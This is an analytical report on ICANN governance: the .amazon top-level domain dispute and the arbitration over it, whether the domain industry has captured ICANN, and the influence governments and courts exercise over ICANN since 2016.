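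Alain Pellet, a law professor whom ICANN had engaged to make public-interest objections to applications, had separately objected in March 2013, arguing that .amazon would harm the people of the region. On 27 January 2014 an outside expert, Luca Radicati di Brozolo, dismissed his objection, finding no likelihood of "material detriment". Radicati reasoned that Amazon had used its name in the region for nearly two decades with no evidence of harm, that nobody from the region had applied for the domain, and that names such as .amazonia were still available. He also found reason to doubt Pellet's independence, since Pellet had represented Brazil and Peru in other cases.

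The lack of a rival application is weak evidence that the region didn't need the name, because applying was expensive and ICANN had opened only one application window. Radicati also believed that Brazil and Peru had stopped objecting. Neither Pellet nor Amazon had told him about the GAC's advice. The arbitrators later found this omission troubling, but doubted that knowing about the advice would have changed his view on harm.

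The decision rested with the New gTLD Program Committee, a group of directors to whom the Board had delegated its powers over the application round. The committee asked Jérôme Passa, a French law professor, whether Brazil or Peru had a legal right to the name. He reported on 31 March 2014 that neither country had such a right under international law or its own national law. He added that Amazon's trademarks didn't entitle it to the domain either.

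On 14 May 2014 the committee refused all three applications. It cited the 2012 rules, which attached a "strong presumption" to GAC consensus advice, and repeated two points from the early warning without explaining why those points justified a refusal. Another committee of directors rejected Amazon's request for reconsideration that August.

### The arbitrators' ruling

Amazon began an IRP case on 1 March 2016, and the arbitrators held a two-day hearing in Los Angeles in May 2017. They signed their declaration on 10 July and, according to Domain Incite, delivered it on 11 July.

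The two arbitrators in the majority, Robert Bonner and Robert O'Brien, accepted that the GAC didn't have to explain its advice under the bylaws of the time. But they held that the advice needed a well-founded basis in public policy, and that the directors had to be able to find that basis in the record. They considered four possible reasons:

- Peru had claimed that "Amazon" was a listed geographic name, which was false.
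- Brazil and Peru had claimed legal rights to the name, but Passa had found that they had none.
- The name matched one word of ACTO's English title. The majority thought this unlikely to mislead anyone, especially as people usually call the organisation by its Spanish acronym, OTCA.
- The region would lose the chance to use the domain for public purposes. The majority accepted that this was a genuine policy concern, but both outside experts had found that the loss would do no harm.

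On the last point, the majority also relied on an ICANN rule that losing a domain to another applicant doesn't by itself count as harm. That rule applied to community objections such as Pellet's, not to GAC advice, and the majority conceded that it wasn't decisive. The experts' findings were stronger support, because the directors had commissioned one of the reports themselves and didn't explain why they disagreed with it.

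That left only the presumption in favour of the GAC's advice. Akram Atallah, a senior ICANN executive who had attended the committee's meetings, testified that consensus advice set the bar "too high for the Board to say no". He also said that the directors had not inquired for themselves whether the advice had a sound policy basis. The majority concluded that the directors had turned a strong presumption into a conclusive one, which gave the GAC a veto that ICANN's rules didn't provide. It also concluded that their judgement was almost impossible to check because they had given no adequate reasons of their own.

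The majority also found that the GAC had treated Amazon unfairly. ICANN's bylaws required its constituent bodies, as well as the Board, to follow fair procedures, so the GAC should at least have accepted a written statement from a company whose application it might oppose. Its refusal weakened the presumption, and the Board hadn't taken that into account.

The arbitrators rejected one of Amazon's arguments, that ICANN had discriminated against it. Amazon pointed to a Brazilian oil company that had obtained .ipiranga, the name of a waterway mentioned in Brazil's national anthem. The arbitrators found no discrimination because no government had objected to .ipiranga, so ICANN's directors had never had to decide whether to allow it.

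The third arbitrator, Howard Matz, agreed with the result and dissented only from part of the reasoning, although Domain Incite describes the ruling as 2-to-1. He thought that an IRP panel could judge the Board's conduct but not the GAC's. He also considered the supposed unfairness harmless, because Amazon had lobbied Germany, Australia, the United Kingdom and Luxembourg before the Durban decision. He is convincing about Amazon's access to governments, but private lobbying is a poor substitute for answering a false statement in front of the governments about to decide, even if, as Matz believed, they already knew that the name wasn't listed.

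Matz also gave the directors more credit. They had considered the applications at seven meetings and read submissions from both sides, so he didn't accept that they had simply obeyed the GAC. He still ruled against ICANN because the inquiry had produced no well-founded reason for refusal. He considered cultural sensitivity a legitimate ground but thought Brazil and Peru had failed to support it. He wrote that they could have supplied opinion surveys, statements from native communities, resolutions by existing organisations, or evidence from historians and scientists. He would have upheld the refusal if the GAC had received some of that material.

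Amazon had asked the arbitrators to direct ICANN to grant the applications. The arbitrators instead recommended that the Board promptly re-evaluate them and give its reasons if it refused again. ICANN had to reimburse Amazon $163,045.51 in arbitration costs, but each side paid its own lawyers.

That September, Brazil's ambassador complained to the Board that all three arbitrators were American, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Reconsider the .Amazon Domain Applications*. The article responds that the rules had allowed ICANN to appoint someone from another country. This is a fair defense of ICANN, but it wouldn't have reassured Brazil, which wasn't a party to the case and had no say in choosing the arbitrators.

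### Talks with the eight governments

Digital Watch's *New ICANN resolution on .amazon* reported that the Board first asked one of its committees for options. In October 2017 the Board asked the GAC for any further information on the policy reasons behind its advice. In its communiqué from Abu Dhabi that November, the GAC instead advised the Board to continue facilitating talks between Amazon and ACTO's members, "with a view to reaching a mutually acceptable solution" that would allow the use of .amazon. The GAC later replied to the Board's request that it had nothing to add. The Board accepted the November advice in February 2018, and ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, became the mediator.

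ACTO's members had already rejected an offer from Amazon in 2015. Amazon made new ones in October 2017 and February 2018. The governments turned these down in September 2018, saying the domain couldn't go ahead without their consent. On 25 October the Board lifted the 2014 refusal and told staff to resume processing the applications. ACTO asked the Board to reconsider, and it declined in January 2019.

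In March 2019 Ecuador explained to the Board what the governments meant by sharing control of the domain. The table compares the governments' position with the terms Amazon offered.

| Issue | ACTO's members | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial names, such as kindle.amazon | Amazon controls them | Amazon controls them |
| Names connected with the region | Each country reserves those relevant to its sovereignty and heritage | Nine for ACTO and its members to use, and up to 1,500 that nobody may use |
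| Future names | A committee through which the eight countries can object | A joint steering committee, which ACTO said could only make suggestions |
| Meaning of "culture and heritage" | Includes towns, rivers, foods, plants and animals | Indigenous groups, national symbols and a few specified words |

The governments demanded less than a general veto over Amazon's use of the domain, although Domain Incite describes the demand as essentially a veto. Ecuador's letter left commercial names to Amazon, and Brazil told the Board that the committee would deal with a limited number of issues and represent both sides equally. Still, a committee with equal representation could have blocked names that Amazon wanted.

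ICANN and ACTO disagreed about why the talks failed. Marby wrote that ACTO had repeatedly postponed and cancelled meetings, while ACTO's secretary-general, Alexandra Moreira, said that Amazon had broken off the negotiations. *Amazon beats South America! Dot-brand contracts now signed* (Murphy, 2019) attributes the failure largely to disputes within ACTO during Venezuela's political crisis.

The Board's refusal of Amazon's applications stood until October 2018, so the governments lost nothing by delaying an agreement. Once the Board lifted the refusal, Amazon could expect eventual approval and had less reason to improve its offer.

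### Approval and Colombia's challenge

On 10 March 2019 the Board gave the two sides four more weeks. If they couldn't agree, Amazon was to submit its own proposal, which it did on 17 April. On 15 May, 22 months after the arbitrators had called for a prompt re-evaluation, the Board found the proposal acceptable and concluded that there was no public policy reason to stop the applications.

The Board treated the Abu Dhabi advice as replacing the 2013 advice. It reasoned that it had complied by facilitating talks for more than a year, so it never held a vote to reject GAC advice, which would have required a 60% majority. The GAC had asked for talks aimed at a mutually acceptable solution and hadn't made agreement a condition, so the Board's reading was the better one, though the governments could object that nobody had found such a solution. If approval had depended on an agreement, ACTO could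 have blocked the domain indefinitely by refusing every offer.

Colombia asked the Board to reconsider, and ICANN put the applications on hold in June 2019 (Murphy, 2019, *amazon frozen AGAIN as endless government games continue*). Colombia complained that the Board had ignored a letter containing its legal concerns and alternative ways of governing the domain. It also objected that ICANN had published the meeting's agenda only a day in advance.

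The Board answered in ICANN's *Reconsideration Request 19-1* (2019) that Colombia had addressed the letter to Amazon and only copied ICANN's leaders, and that the Board had considered the same arguments in letters from ACTO and Brazil. It said the agenda was late because it had urgent business on registration data. The Board rejected the request on 8 September without opposition, though two directors abstained because of conflicts of interest, according to Domain Incite's *Another victory for Amazon as ICANN rejects Colombian appeal*.

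The United States changed its position again that November and withdrew its support for the GAC's consensus. Murphy notes that this coincided with Amazon hiring David Redl, a recent head of NTIA, as a consultant. The timing looks bad, but the withdrawal can't explain the outcome, because the Board had already approved the applications and rejected Colombia's challenge.

Amazon signed its contract for .amazon on 19 December 2019 (ICANN, *amazon Registry Agreement*, 2019). ACTO made a last request for talks on 21 May 2020. All three domains entered the root on 2 June (Murphy, *Amazon finally gets its dot-brands despite last-minute government plea*, 2020).

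### What Amazon promised

Amazon made its promises to the region as public interest commitments and set out the details in a registration policy it submitted in September 2019 (Amazon, 2019).

ACTO may request up to nine names for itself and its members, enough for one each. They can be the names of indigenous groups, national symbols, or certain words such as "forest" and "rainforest" in English, Dutch, Portuguese or Spanish. They can also be a member's two-letter country code, but not the full name of a country.

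The governments can use these nine names but don't control them. Amazon registers them in its own name, partly because only the trademark owner, its affiliates and its licensees may register names in a brand domain. The Board noted in its reply to Colombia that this rule doesn't stop others from using the names. Amazon also hosts the websites, or the links that redirect visitors to existing sites. The websites must be noncommercial and can't include content from users. The governments also may not use them to disparage Amazon, which could be awkward for a state that might want to criticise the company's effect on the region.

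ACTO also had two years from the start of the contract, until December 2021, to ask Amazon to block up to 1,500 culturally significant names for as long as the contract lasts. Names already in use and Amazon's own trademarks didn't qualify. Amazon may reject a name it reasonably considers outside the rules, and ACTO can challenge the rejection through ICANN's procedure for disputes over public interest commitments.

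These commitments give the governments enforceable protection, which is more than the 2012 rules gave them, but no share in running the domain. ACTO and Brazil made the same point when ICANN published the commitments for comment. ICANN received only four comments in a month, and Murphy complained that it had published the text without the announcement he had been promised.

Amazon spent eight years pursuing .amazon but has made little visible use of it. About a year after the domain entered the root, Domain Incite found six working names, including kindle.amazon and alexa.amazon, all of which redirected to the company's ordinary website. ABTdomain, a service that tracks new registrations, recorded none in .amazon in the 90 days before 16 October 2025. Amazon may value the domain mainly because nobody else can have it, and the governments objected to giving it away for the same reason.

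### Reasons, deadlines and the 2026 rules

Since October 2016, ICANN's bylaws have required advisory committees to give a rationale for their advice. This was a significant change, because Dryden's testimony in the .africa case indicated that the GAC had no agreed rationale for its objections to applications. Governments can support the same result for different reasons, or let it pass as a favour to a neighbour. Having to agree on a reason makes consensus harder to reach, but it allows the applicant to respond to that reason and the directors to assess it.

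The rules for the 2026 round still protect geographic names by category, and the categories don't include rivers or other natural features. A company could therefore apply for a name like .amazon without a government's permission, though governments could still oppose it. The directors can no longer rely on the "strong presumption" they used in 2014, so governments would have a better chance of persuading them with the kind of evidence that Matz described.

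The new rules do less to prevent a stalemate. The bylaws set no deadline for ending talks when the Board and the GAC disagree. The Board set a firm deadline for Amazon and ACTO only in March 2019, more than a year after it had agreed to facilitate their negotiations. It could set one at the start of the next dispute and say then how it will decide if the two sides don't agree.

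## Whether the industry has captured ICANN

Critics accuse the domain industry of capturing ICANN more often than they accuse governments. On the mailing list of ICANN's At-Large community, Leibovitch (2025) called the multistakeholder model "a smokescreen to enable an industry to regulate itself". The critical essay on CircleID warns that ICANN is becoming "a glorified trade association".

The testable form of the charge is that the companies that pay ICANN and sit in its working groups get rules that favour them over users and registrants (the people and organisations that hold domain names). They might do this with money, by outnumbering others where policy is made, or by hiring the people who regulate them.

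Evidence of capture would have to show that the industry repeatedly gets its way despite other groups' objections, at the expense of registrants or users, and for reasons that don't stand up to scrutiny. Influence alone wouldn't be enough, because every regulator listens to the companies it regulates.

### Money

ICANN gets most of its money from registries and registrars, but the idea of charging a fee on each domain name came from someone else. According to CircleID's *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders*, Ron Andruff, a member of ICANN's business constituency, proposed a charge of 25 cents per name per year in 2002. ICANN had a tiny staff, and the companies selling names understood the market better than their customers did. The fee would pay for ICANN to develop its own expertise, which made it less dependent on the industry's knowledge but also increased its reliance on the industry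 for money.

The fee gives ICANN a reason to want more registrations, but not higher prices, because the charge is the same whatever a name costs. ICANN therefore had little to gain directly in the pricing disputes from letting registries charge more.

### Who attends and who speaks

The share of people at ICANN meetings who said they came from the domain sector rose from 17% in Marrakech in 2016 to 39% in Montreal in 2019, according to a CircleID essay. ICANN then dropped this breakdown from its reports. Location may explain part of the increase, because Montreal is much closer than Marrakech to the industry's many North American companies.

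People can also attend a meeting without making policy. ICANN's 82nd meeting, in 2025, drew 1,369 people in person, but sessions averaged 57 people in the room. About eight sessions ran at once, so some 450 people were in sessions at any time. The essay concludes that most attendees come to do business with each other. If so, the growth in industry attendance is weak evidence of who writes the rules. Of the 25 best-attended sessions, 11 involved the GAC, the governments' committee.

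The Mumbai meeting in March 2026 had 1,517 people in person and 678 online, with an average of 47 in the room per session. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, Lu Heng, who runs a company in the internet address business, objects that 47 people are not a mandate. BTW Media's *Forty-seven people in the room* points out that the number comes from headcounts midway through sessions and leaves out everyone online. A test of capture would also need to know who was in the room, which the average doesn't show.

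Low turnout was already a problem in 2009, when ICANN's *GNSO Participation Study* reported that chairs had cancelled some working group calls because too few members joined. When few people turn up, those whose employers pay them to attend have an advantage, but not all of them work for registries and registrars. A critic's blog post, *Unbalanced ICANN Working Group Participation Harms Domain Name Owners* (2021), counted the words that members of one working group spoke. Jay Chapman, whom the post treats as a voice for registrants, spoke 5% of the words. A representative of the World Intellectual Property Organization spoke nearly three times as much, and a trademark lawyer was also prominent. Registrants may well have lost out in that group, but to trademark interests and intergovernmental bodies rather than to the companies that sell domain names.

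Anyone can submit written comments, but it is doubtful how much influence they have. *Public Participation in ICANN*, by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, examined about 100,000 postings to ICANN's early mailing lists and forums. Support for or opposition to a proposal did not correlate strongly with the Board's decision. A reply on CircleID argued that counting unauthenticated comments was the wrong test, because ICANN also gathers views through its councils and committees. This is a fair objection, since a campaign can produce thousands of identical messages. But the study can't show whether the Board was weighing arguments or listening to someone else, because a weak correlation would be expected in either case.

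van Klyton, Arrieta-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance*, looked for power in the way people talk. They ran software over transcripts of ten GNSO groups' meetings from 2011 to 2020 and found three habits of speech, including praise for participation itself and for the status quo. They concluded that this language entrenches a structure that favours some stakeholders. The study is exploratory, and it infers dominance from choice of words. It doesn't show which group got the rule it wanted.

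### What participants and outsiders think

If one group had plainly taken over ICANN, the others might lose confidence in it. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, interviewed 467 insiders between October 2018 and July 2019: all 30 people who had served on the Board since 2015, 132 staff, and 305 community participants (about 41% of those invited). They also interviewed 62 "informed outsiders", who worked on internet governance but not at ICANN.

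| Group | Mean confidence in ICANN, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) |
|---|---|
| Staff | 3.11 |
| Board | 3.00 |
| Academics at ICANN | 2.79 |
| Government participants | 2.58 |
| Registries and registrars | 2.45 |
| Technical community | 2.42 |
| Other business | 2.39 |
| Civil society | 2.39 |
| Informed outsiders | 2.18 |

Registries and registrars had barely more confidence in ICANN than civil society did, and the differences between stakeholder groups were too small to be statistically reliable. Confidence was highest among the people who run ICANN and lower among those less involved in it.

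A separate survey covered 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations. Half of them couldn't or didn't rate ICANN. The rest gave it an average of 1.7 out of 3, which placed it fifth among 14 global institutions and slightly ahead of the World Bank. Civil society leaders gave it 1.47, the lowest score of any sector.

These results count against the idea that everyone but the industry regards ICANN as a sham. They are weaker evidence about whether the industry has captured it. People who had given up on ICANN were unlikely to be in the main sample, and nearly all the interviews took place before the disputes over .org. People can also have confidence in an organisation where power is unequal. A later paper on ICANN, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), found that participants' views on inequality had no relationship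 to how legitimate they considered the organisation.

### Careers

Peter Dengate Thrush chaired the Board when it approved the programme of new top-level domains in June 2011. His term ended that week, and within weeks he became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, which planned to apply for some of the new domains. In December 2011 the Board adopted a rule that directors who approve an application must wait 12 months before working for any company involved in it.

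The rule didn't cover votes on the programme as a whole, like the one Dengate Thrush had taken part in, and it didn't cover staff. Akram Atallah, who had run the ICANN division that deals with registries and registrars, left in 2018 to become chief executive of Donuts, then the largest operator of new domains. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, went on to advise Abry Partners, the private equity firm that bought Donuts.

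None of these moves proves that anyone favoured a future employer, since people who know a small industry tend to find their next job in it. But a senior official who hopes to work for a registry has a reason not to antagonise one, and a rule that covers only directors and single applications does little to reduce that incentive.

Volunteers have conflicts of interest too. People who join GNSO working groups must file statements of interest, but lawyers can withhold their clients' names. When the GNSO tried to update these rules, the house of registries and registrars voted the changes down because the new version kept the lawyers' exemption, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN financial data dump a damp squib?*. The other house had approved the changes unanimously. A Council committee had checked 351 statements and estimated that no more than 0.03% used the exemption. Domain Incite takes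 that to mean one person, but one in 351 is about 0.3%. The registries and registrars were asking for more disclosure in this case, although their vote left the old exemption in place.

### Price caps on .org and .info

Until 2019, the registries for .org, .info and .biz could raise the price they charged registrars for each name by no more than 10% a year. Their contracts were due to expire on 30 June 2019, and ICANN's staff began negotiating new ones in May 2018, mostly by telephone. Staff wanted to use the standard contract for new top-level domains, which has no price cap. The fullest account is the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022), the ruling in Namecheap's first case.

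In January 2019 staff briefed the Board at a workshop with no minutes. Two weeks later a staff member told the .biz registry that "we received the 'all clear'" on dropping the price caps. ICANN then asked for public comments and received more than 4,000, nearly all of them opposed. Many came from a template that the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain investors, had put online. Staff briefed the Board again in June at another closed workshop. On 30 June they renewed the contracts without caps and without a Board vote.

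Removing the caps had some justification. Dennis Carlton, an economist ICANN hired in 2009, had concluded that caps on new domains would do consumers little good, and more than 1,200 domains already operated without them. But .org was an established domain, and a charity that has used the same .org address for twenty years can't switch to a cheaper one as easily as someone choosing their first domain name can shop around.

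The registrar Namecheap asked for reconsideration and then filed an IRP case. In December 2022 the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws over .org and .info. ICANN had not acted openly, had let staff make a policy decision that belonged to the Board, and had not followed the procedures meant to ensure that it serves the global public interest. The panel found that Namecheap had brought its .biz claim too late, and it rejected a claim of discrimination. It took no view on whether the price caps should have stayed.

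The panel recommended, among other things, that ICANN consider hiring an economist to study .org and .info. In a paper for the Board, ICANN (2024) reported the conclusion of the economist, Gregory Leonard, that neither domain had "substantial and durable market power", partly because the registries hadn't raised prices much since gaining the freedom to do so. Namecheap replied that he hadn't estimated demand, and that the registries might simply be waiting for the case to end. In November 2024 the Board decided to leave both domains uncapped.

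In summer 2025, the California court that had confirmed the ruling declined to make ICANN negotiate new price caps. It found that ICANN had considered the recommendations, so there was nothing left to enforce (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). Namecheap dropped its second IRP in November.

The nonprofit that runs .org has not raised its price since 2019. *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the company that runs .info has raised its price from $10.84 to $19. That 75% rise is well above inflation, but six increases of 10%, which the old contracts allowed, would have brought the price to $19.20. Removing the caps has therefore cost registrants little so far. If Namecheap was right that the registries were waiting for the litigation to end, prices should now start to rise faster.

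This case is good evidence that registries can get what they want from ICANN through private talks, without a vote and against almost unanimous opposition. But a registrar led the challenge, because registrars pay the higher prices first, so the case is poor evidence that the industry acts as a single group.

### The sale of the .org registry

In November 2019, less than five months after the price caps on .org ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The Internet Society is a nonprofit that supports internet development and had controlled .org since 2002. Ethos, which Chehadé was advising, planned to turn the registry into a for-profit company.

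Many nonprofits objected that, without a price cap, an investor would make them pay for the purchase through higher fees. ICANN could refuse a change of control under its contract with the registry. In February 2020 Maarten Botterman, the Board's chair, wrote to the Internet Society that ICANN had "heard loud and clear" that .org registrants feared the society would abandon the commitments it had made in 2002. Namecheap asked an emergency arbitrator to halt the deal, and he refused in March.

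On 15 April, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to reject the sale. His office supervises charities in the state, including ICANN. The Board refused its consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a nonprofit with a company that would answer to investors, and to the roughly $360 million of debt the registry would have to carry.

Botterman's letter shows the Board had doubts two months before Becerra wrote, but nobody can tell whether it would have refused the sale without his letter. Either way, the Board turned down a buyer that had a former ICANN chief executive among its advisers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it does whatever registries want. But the sale would have benefited only one registry's owners, so the rest of the industry lost nothing when it failed.

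### The price of .com

The price Verisign can charge for .com domains depends on the US government as well as ICANN. The Commerce Department froze it at $7.85 in 2012 under an agreement with Verisign that still applies. In 2018, the department agreed to allow increases of up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period. ICANN still had to change its own contract with Verisign, and did so in March 2020 despite thousands of critical comments. Verisign separately promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on the security of the domain name system.

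Verisign's promise to pay ICANN $4 million a year is the best evidence that money influences ICANN's decisions, because the two organizations announced it at the same time as the price increases. But the payment was only about 3% of ICANN's income, and the US government had already accepted the increases.

Verisign will raise the wholesale price of a .com name from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, the full 7% increase allowed. Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, recalls that the Biden administration wanted lower prices when the agreement was last up for renewal. Verisign responded that registrars' retail prices needed regulating instead. Registrars set their own prices, but they compete for customers, and they must all buy .com names from Verisign.

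Verisign kept 68% of its revenue as operating profit in 2025, and its price for a .com name could reach $13.42 by the end of the current contract period, according to Domain Name Wire's *VeriSign announces price increase* (2026). The .com and .net domains together had 176.1 million names in early 2026, or 45% of the world's total (Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026)). Most are in .com, so a 71-cent price increase brings Verisign more than $100 million a year once every customer has paid it. Because the contract normally renews, no rival can offer to run .com for less.

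| Domain | Limit on wholesale price rises | Most the limit allows over six years | Recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 7% in four years out of six, agreed with the US government | 31% | $10.26 to $10.97 in November 2026 |
| .net | 10% a year, agreed with ICANN | 77% | $10.91 to $12.00 in March 2027 |
| .info | None since 2019 | No limit | $10.84 to $19 since 2019 |
| .org | None since 2019 | No limit | Unchanged since 2019 |

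The .net increase that Murphy (2026) reported in August in *net prices going up* is also the largest the contract allows. The tightest of these limits is the one a government helped set. But Commerce also agreed to terms that leave Verisign with a very large margin, so capture of ICANN can't fully explain the price of .com.

### Capture or influence

ICANN's defenders can point out that other groups also hold seats and votes, and that registries and registrars accepted costly new duties on DNS abuse. They can also argue that people who run registries have knowledge of them that nobody else has. Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven people who had worked on the IANA transition, wrote in 2022 that its reforms "appear to be working as intended", and cited the negotiators' stress tests for capture. Drazek worked for Verisign, but the group also included academics such as Mueller, who has often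 criticised ICANN. The seven advised anyone with doubts to rely on the regular accountability reviews, which the Board has since paused.

CircleID's essay treats that pause as a sign of capture, because registries and registrars supported it and a full review might have reduced their power. Before ICANN reorganised itself in the early 2000s, generic registries, registrars and country-code managers were three of seven constituencies in a single body that made policy on names. Country-code managers have since gained the ccNSO, and generic registries and registrars have gained their own house in the GNSO. The essay is right about who gained. But the country-code managers said they supported the pause because of the workload of reviews, which is plausible, and the essay has no direct evidence that they had another reason.

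The industry's clearest gains came in contract negotiations over price, where registrants are not represented, whereas other groups have votes in GNSO policy-making. Studies of who attends and speaks at meetings therefore miss the negotiations in which registries have gained most.

Registries have had too much influence over the terms of their own contracts, and ICANN broke its rules when it gave two of them what they wanted. But the evidence doesn't support the critics' broader charge that the industry controls ICANN as a whole. The Board blocked the .org sale, and economists gave the Board a respectable reason for leaving prices alone.

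A better test would count who won every decision on which the industry and other groups disagreed. None of the studies of participation or legitimacy does this. ICANN could make the count easier by publishing minutes of staff briefings to the Board on contracts, and by bringing back the figures on which sectors attend its meetings.

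## What power governments and courts hold over ICANN since 2016

Since October 2016 no government has had to approve changes to the root zone. But ICANN is still an American corporation, subject to American law, and registries and registrars must obey the laws of the countries where they do business. Governments can therefore impose through legislation what they can only recommend in their advisory role at ICANN. Courts can go further and stop a private body from governing itself, as has happened to Africa's internet address registry.

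### American law and sanctions

Because ICANN is incorporated in California, the state's attorney general was able to press its Board over the proposed sale of .org. American judges can also give ICANN orders. In April 2016, a federal judge barred it from handing .africa to ZA Central Registry while DotConnectAfrica's lawsuit continued.

In another case, victims of terrorist attacks had won damages against Iran in American courts but couldn't collect them, so they asked a court to make ICANN hand over Iran's country-code domain, .ir. Related claims sought the domains of Syria and North Korea. In August 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington refused. It assumed, without deciding, that a country-code domain could be property, but held that a forced transfer would harm too many people outside the case. The US government had supported ICANN. The ruling makes such a seizure unlikely.

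Sanctions give the US government a more direct hold. ICANN needs a licence from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) to deal with people in some sanctioned countries. ICANN had obtained licences in the past, but its terms for would-be registrars said that it had no duty to apply for one and that OFAC might refuse. An Iranian company could therefore meet all of ICANN's requirements and still be unable to become a registrar.

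The second phase of the accountability work included a group on jurisdiction. Brazil argued that no single country's courts and legislature should have authority over a global body, and wanted ICANN to have immunity from American law for its core functions. Others thought immunity would make ICANN harder to hold to account. In 2017 the leaders of the work concluded that neither immunity nor moving ICANN out of the United States could win consensus, and Brazil formally dissented from the group's report.

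The final recommendations, which the Board adopted in November 2019, were narrower. Under them, ICANN should use its best efforts to get licences for otherwise qualified applicants, and look into a general licence that would make individual ones unnecessary. It should also make clear to registrars in other countries that signing an ICANN contract doesn't by itself oblige them to follow American sanctions.

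Moving ICANN abroad would have caused a problem, because the Empowered Community's power to remove directors rests on California statute. Other countries also have courts and sanctions. The European address registry, RIPE NCC, is a Dutch association, so it has to freeze the registrations of organisations under European Union sanctions. Those organisations can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them. Partial immunity would have answered Brazil's objection better than a move.

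American sanctions don't seem to have interfered with the root zone so far. IANA was still processing changes to Russia's .ru and Syria's .sy in July 2026. But a president can extend sanctions by executive order, without asking ICANN or waiting for Congress, so whether that continues depends partly on American restraint.

### Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, asking ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, a domain left over from the Soviet Union. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of websites under those domains and to shut down the root servers in Russia. Ukraine separately asked RIPE NCC to withdraw Russian members' IP addresses.

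Fedorov argued that Russia was using websites to spread propaganda and incite violence, and was attacking Ukraine's networks. He said removing the domains would push users towards reliable information elsewhere.

Marby refused on 2 March, replying that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its policies didn't let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. ICANN didn't control security certificates either, and independent operators ran the root servers. He also warned that taking sides would destroy trust in the system. RIPE NCC refused as well.

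ICANN was right not to delete .ru, mainly because doing so would have cut off hospitals, banks and the remaining independent media along with the government, while state broadcasters could have moved to .com. Russia had passed a law in 2019 to create a national domain name system, so it could have told its internet providers to use its own copy of the records. People outside the country would then have been the most likely to lose access to Russian websites.

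Ukraine's argument that neutrality can help an aggressor still deserved an answer, and that March a group of engineers, researchers and politicians led by Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House proposed one. They opposed disconnecting a country but suggested that internet operators agree on narrow blocklists of military and propaganda sites. Their proposal would not have involved ICANN or the root zone.

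The end of American oversight probably made it easier for ICANN to refuse Ukraine's request. Under the old IANA contract, Ukraine could have appealed to the US government, which would have had to either turn down a country it was arming or confirm Russia's long-standing claims about American control.

### European law on registration data

Governments have more influence over the companies that carry out ICANN's rules than over ICANN. Article 28 of the European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in December 2022, requires member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate registration data, have procedures for verifying it, and publish the parts that aren't personal. These companies must also answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours, while ICANN's registration data policy normally allows 30 days.

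The directive covers companies outside the EU that offer these services within it, and requires them to appoint a representative there. It therefore applies to Verisign, which runs .com under a contract with ICANN. It also covers Europe's country-code registries.

The EU took two years to get from the European Commission's proposal to the final text, while ICANN needed just over seven to bring its registration data policy into force. The EU was somewhat slower than this comparison suggests, because a directive has no practical effect until member states write it into national law. They had until October 2024 to do so, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they hadn't fully done it. Differences between these national laws also create the kind of inconsistency that a global policy is meant to prevent.

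The directive encourages member states to take account of standards from multistakeholder bodies as far as possible. ICANN can therefore still influence the details, but it can't use a contract to overrule the law. It tried something close to this in May 2018, when the EU's privacy regulation took effect. EPAG, a German registrar, had decided to stop collecting data on a domain's administrative and technical contacts, although its ICANN contract required it to. ICANN sued in Bonn, but the court refused to order EPAG to collect the data because ICANN hadn't shown that it was necessary. An appeal court agreed that summer.

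CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026*, an opinion essay, describes a wider shift in which states exercise power through security policy and criminal law while ICANN and similar bodies remain formally unchanged. Its examples include the UN Cybercrime Convention, whose data-access provisions affect registries. NIS2 is a clearer case because it gives registries specific duties and a deadline. Neither gives a government control of the root zone, but much of ICANN's policy work concerns the duties of registries and registrars, which a legislature can set before the GNSO finishes discussing them.

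### What the United Nations decided in December 2025

Some governments wanted states to have a larger collective role. In a February 2022 joint statement, Russia and China called for equal rights in governing the internet, defended each state's right to regulate its own "national segment", and asked for greater involvement by the International Telecommunication Union. They and others could press for such changes during the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.

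Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, reports that late drafts in the negotiations met objections to dozens of paragraphs and that the General Assembly's president had to intervene. The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 17 December 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi‑stakeholder in nature". Governments, companies, civil society and engineers are all to take part "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", which leaves room to argue about who has which role. The section on internet governance doesn't mention ICANN.

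The resolution also made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum. Until then, the Assembly had renewed its mandate for fixed periods. The UN secretariat estimated that this and the related work on funding would cost about $1.4 million and require six posts, and warned that it might not have the cash. The Forum still can't make binding decisions. Its first global meeting since the change is due in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026*.

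Delegations explained their positions on the day of adoption, and Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) has a transcript.

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Supported the multistakeholder model and objected to international organisations legitimising "international governance of the Internet" |
| Group of 77 and China | Regretted weaker wording on a dialogue among governments |
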